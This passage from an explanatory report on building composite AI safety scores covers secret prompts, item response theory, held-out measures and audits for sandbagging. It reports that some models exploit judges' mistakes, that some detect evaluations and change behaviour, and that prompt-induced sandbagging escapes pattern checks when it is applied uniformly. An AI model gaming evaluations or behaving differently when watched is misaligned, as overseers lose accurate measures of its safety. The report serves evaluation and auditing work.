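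The online practice test adds another risk because it uses the private evaluator. A developer who sees the evaluator's verdicts can learn which of its mistakes to exploit, as the models trained on medical rubrics did with their judges. Limiting practice runs, or returning only a total score instead of a verdict on each reply, would make this harder.

MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* (2025) describes version 1.1, which tests only one prompt and one reply at a time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that several leading models earned Good or Very Good under ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when the prompts included jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are designed to make models less safe, so the drop doesn't prove that anyone had tuned a model for the ordinary test. However, keeping prompts secret cannot make a grade apply to conditions the test didn't cover.

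Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the prompts are fair or whether the evaluator judged the responses correctly, so they have to trust the builder. And it doesn't stop some models from recognising a test. The International AI Safety Report (2026) warns that some can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

### Replacing prompts without losing the comparison

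Testing a system can reveal secret prompts to its developer, since a developer that hosts its own model could find every official prompt in its logs. MLCommons says that it updates its prompts regularly, which limits how long a leaked set is useful.

Regular replacement makes scores from different dates hard to compare. The security company F5 publishes a composite security score called CASI, and its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* shows large drops between two 2026 editions. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 122B-A10B fell from 91.03 to 73.31, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano from 91.49 to 74.73. The weights of a released open model do not change by themselves, so Qwen's drop probably reflects a change in the test or in how F5 ran it. A customer who compared only the two scores could conclude that the model had become less safe.

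Item response theory offers a remedy because, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out, its ability estimates stay on one scale even when models answer different subsets of the items. A builder can give one group of models both the old and the new prompts and estimate how difficult the new ones are. Later models then need to answer only the new prompts to be scored on the old scale. This works as long as the new prompts measure the same trait. If the builder has switched from plain requests to elaborate jailbreaks, a common scale would be misleading.

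The same theory makes frequent retesting practical. Spagliardi and colleagues chose each prompt according to a model's earlier answers and could closely reproduce most full rankings with at least 80% fewer prompts. On AIR-Bench 2024, they needed only about six of the 5,694 prompts, a reduction of 99.9%. They also found fixed lists, the same for every model, that used 80% to 99.8% fewer prompts.

Shortening the tests in a composite reduces the work of running it but makes it easier to game. A developer needs to learn only a few prompts to improve a short test's result, and the most informative prompts leak fastest because the builder uses them most often. A short test predicts the full score only while the two remain correlated, and training on the short test would disrupt that correlation. One safeguard is to keep a large secret pool of prompts, draw a different short test from it each time,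 and occasionally run the whole pool as a check.

### A measure kept out of training

A held-out measure tests the same construct as the composite, but nobody uses it to train a model or choose between versions. If the composite keeps rising while the held-out measure stalls or falls, as the score on the physicians' criteria did in one of the medical rubric experiments, the developer may be improving only the proxy.

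A builder first has to know how much the held-out measure should rise when the composite does. Suppose that among earlier models, those that scored ten points higher on the composite usually scored six points higher on the held-out measure. If a new version gains ten points on the composite but only one on the held-out measure, it falls five points short of the expected gain. With 1,000 held-out prompts and results near 70%, the standard error of the change is about two points, so the shortfall is about two and a half standard errors, enough to justify a closer look. To detect a two-point shortfall with the same confidence, the builder would need more than 6,000 prompts.

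The held-out test should have different authors, a different judge and a different format from the composite. But the more the two differ, the less closely their past scores will have correlated, and the harder it is to say how much the held-out score should normally rise when the composite does. A builder can address this by using two held-out tests, one similar to the composite and one very different. If only the very different one stops improving, the model has probably learned something real that does not generalize very far.

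Competing companies can test each other's models. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their internal safety tests on each other's released models. OpenAI's tests covered jailbreaking, hallucination, scheming and how models rank conflicting instructions. A company has little opportunity to tune a finished model to a rival's internal test, at least the first time. If the exchange became routine, each company could learn what the other tends to test for.

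Held-out measures should also cover safety qualities that the composite leaves out. Stanford HAI reports that in recent studies, training to improve one quality, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse. A builder who holds out only a second refusal test would miss this damage.

A held-out test stops protecting a composite score once the developer starts using its results. If the developer tests ten versions and releases the one that does best, the held-out test has become part of the score. An outside body can prevent this by keeping the prompts to itself and reporting only on models the developer has already released, but then any warning comes after the public has started using the model.

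### Auditing the pattern of answers

An auditor can also look for improbable patterns in a model's answers. Suppose four harmful requests have difficulties of −2, −1, 1 and 2, each with a discrimination of 2. One model declines the two easy requests and answers the two hard ones, while another does the reverse. Both have a pass rate of 50% and an estimated ability of 0. At that ability, the first pattern has a probability of about 75%, and the second about 1 in 218,000. The second model may have memorised the hard requests or be behaving differently on some part of the test.

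Person-fit statistics measure this improbability. A common one is

l_z = (ℓ − E[ℓ]) / SD[ℓ]

where ℓ is the logarithm of the probability of the model's actual answers at its estimated ability. The formula subtracts the value we would expect at that ability and divides by the standard deviation, so a strongly negative l_z means that the answers fit the model's ability badly.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on 196 direct requests from HarmBench. They used a hidden instruction to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The researchers call this sandbagging, although here the model tries to look safer than it normally is, not less able. They used three wordings and three scopes:

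- In the uniform version, the model was cautious on every request.
- In the targeted version, it was cautious only in its weakest category of harm.
- In the triggered version, it was cautious only when a certain phrase appeared.

The test flagged any model whose l_z fell below the 10th percentile of 171 ordinary models, which sets the false-alarm rate at 10%. It flagged 90% of the targeted runs and 97% of the triggered ones, and at least 80% with every wording, but only 35% of the uniform runs.

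A check for improbable response patterns misses uniform caution because raising the chance of refusal across the whole test produces a pattern that fits a model that really is stricter. The median change was 1.69 on the ability scale, enough to raise the chance of refusal from 50% to 84% on a request with a discrimination of 1. To detect such a change, the auditor needs to know how the model behaved before. Comparing a 40-item test with an earlier ability estimate caught 84% of the uniform runs, and combining this comparison with the pattern check caught between 94% and 97% in every scope.

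An earlier baseline has its own weaknesses. Real safety improvements also raise a model's ability estimate, so a shift from the baseline is suspicious only if the developer says the model has not changed. If the model was already behaving unusually well when the auditor took the baseline, the auditor may find no shift. An estimate from real conversations would avoid that problem, but developers hold most of the records.

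A 10% false alarm rate can make most flags wrong when few models are sandbagging. If ten models out of 200 are sandbagging selectively, the statistic should catch about nine of them but also flag 19 honest ones. About two thirds of the flagged models would then be honest, so a flag can justify further investigation but isn't enough to accuse a model of sandbagging.

Auditors can also check whether the public gets the same model that earned the score. Meta's special version of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena raised this question. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared answers to 500 chosen items with answers saved earlier. Among 16 services, they correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models and correctly did not separate two listings that seemed to run the same one. The method requires only saved answers and a measure of how much a model's answers to the same item normally vary, so auditors don't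 need access to the model's weights.

All the sandbagging in this study came from instructions in a prompt. The researchers warn that a model trained to sandbag might be harder to catch, and they did not test one trained to evade these checks. The method also reveals little about ordinary proxy substitution. A model trained to refuse any mention of a weapon does so both in the test and in use, so an auditor looking for inconsistency may find none.

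### Rating the benchmarks themselves

A builder can also check the benchmarks before including them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BenchRisk* rates the reliability of language-model benchmarks against 57 ways in which they can fail and 196 measures that reduce those risks. Scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more reliable benchmarks. The 26 entries range from 0.115 to 0.706, and only two score above 0.5. (The listing calls its entries AI models, but the scale rates benchmarks.)

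Builders could use such ratings to keep poor tests out of a composite, or at least to avoid giving them much weight. The public listing identifies entries by code instead of by name, which limits its usefulness for this. The overall rating also averages seven scores, so a benchmark can offset a weakness on one with strength on another. Benchmark authors could respond to the rating as model developers respond to a safety score, by adopting whichever of the 196 measures are easiest to document. A builder would do better to check for failures that matter for the composite, such as an unreliable judge, than to set a minimum overall rating.

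### Changing a composite

Every new criterion redirects developers' effort, so whoever builds the score should treat a change to the formula as an intervention in how developers work. The procedure below gives a sensible order for the safeguards.

1. Write down what the new criterion is for. Then test whether it measures anything that the existing ones do not, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues advise, to avoid adding a near-duplicate.
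2. Predict where effort will move. Suppose a composite weights refusal (k = 3) and resistance to prompt injection (k = 1) equally, and the builder wants to add a test of over-refusal (k = 2). With equal weights for all three, the effort on prompt injection would fall from 10% to 7%. To keep it at 10%, the builder should give prompt injection 37.5% of the weight and each of the others about 31%.
3. Rehearse the change on a small open model. The builder trains one copy on the old formula and one on the new, with the same budget, and compares them on held-out measures. This also gives a rough idea of each k, which the prediction in the previous step had to assume. A small model may respond differently from a large one, so a bad result should count for more than a good one.
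4. Set any floors, and recalculate the ranking under the full range of weights that the builder would be willing to defend.
5. Publish the old and new rankings side by side for the same models, with each criterion's result.

Capability indexes show why the last step is needed, because they change often. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in the company's current Intelligence Index and 14 older ones that it now calls legacy evaluations, some of which have harder successors in the index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro entered the index in fourth place in October 2026. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated, Dealing a Major Blow* (Pearl, 2026) reports that it lost that place about a week later, when the index was updated.

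Scoring every model under both the old and new formulas separates a change in the formula from a change in the model. Suppose a developer's model scored 80 last year, and its successor scores 86 under the old formula and 78 under the new one. The published score would fall by two points, even though the successor gained six under the old formula, because switching to the new formula lowered its score by eight. Scoring models both ways requires the score's builder to keep running the old tests for a while, which costs money and may require keeping old prompts secret for longer.

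Developers also need advance notice of a change if they are to improve what it measures. The builder can keep the prompts secret but announce the quality and its weight early, as IIHS did when it added passenger-side protection to the requirements for its top award. A year later, the builder should compare the results with its prediction. If scores on the new criterion have risen by ten points and the held-out measure has not moved, it should replace the test before considering a higher weight, which would also encourage developers to put more effort into whatever shortcut they have found.
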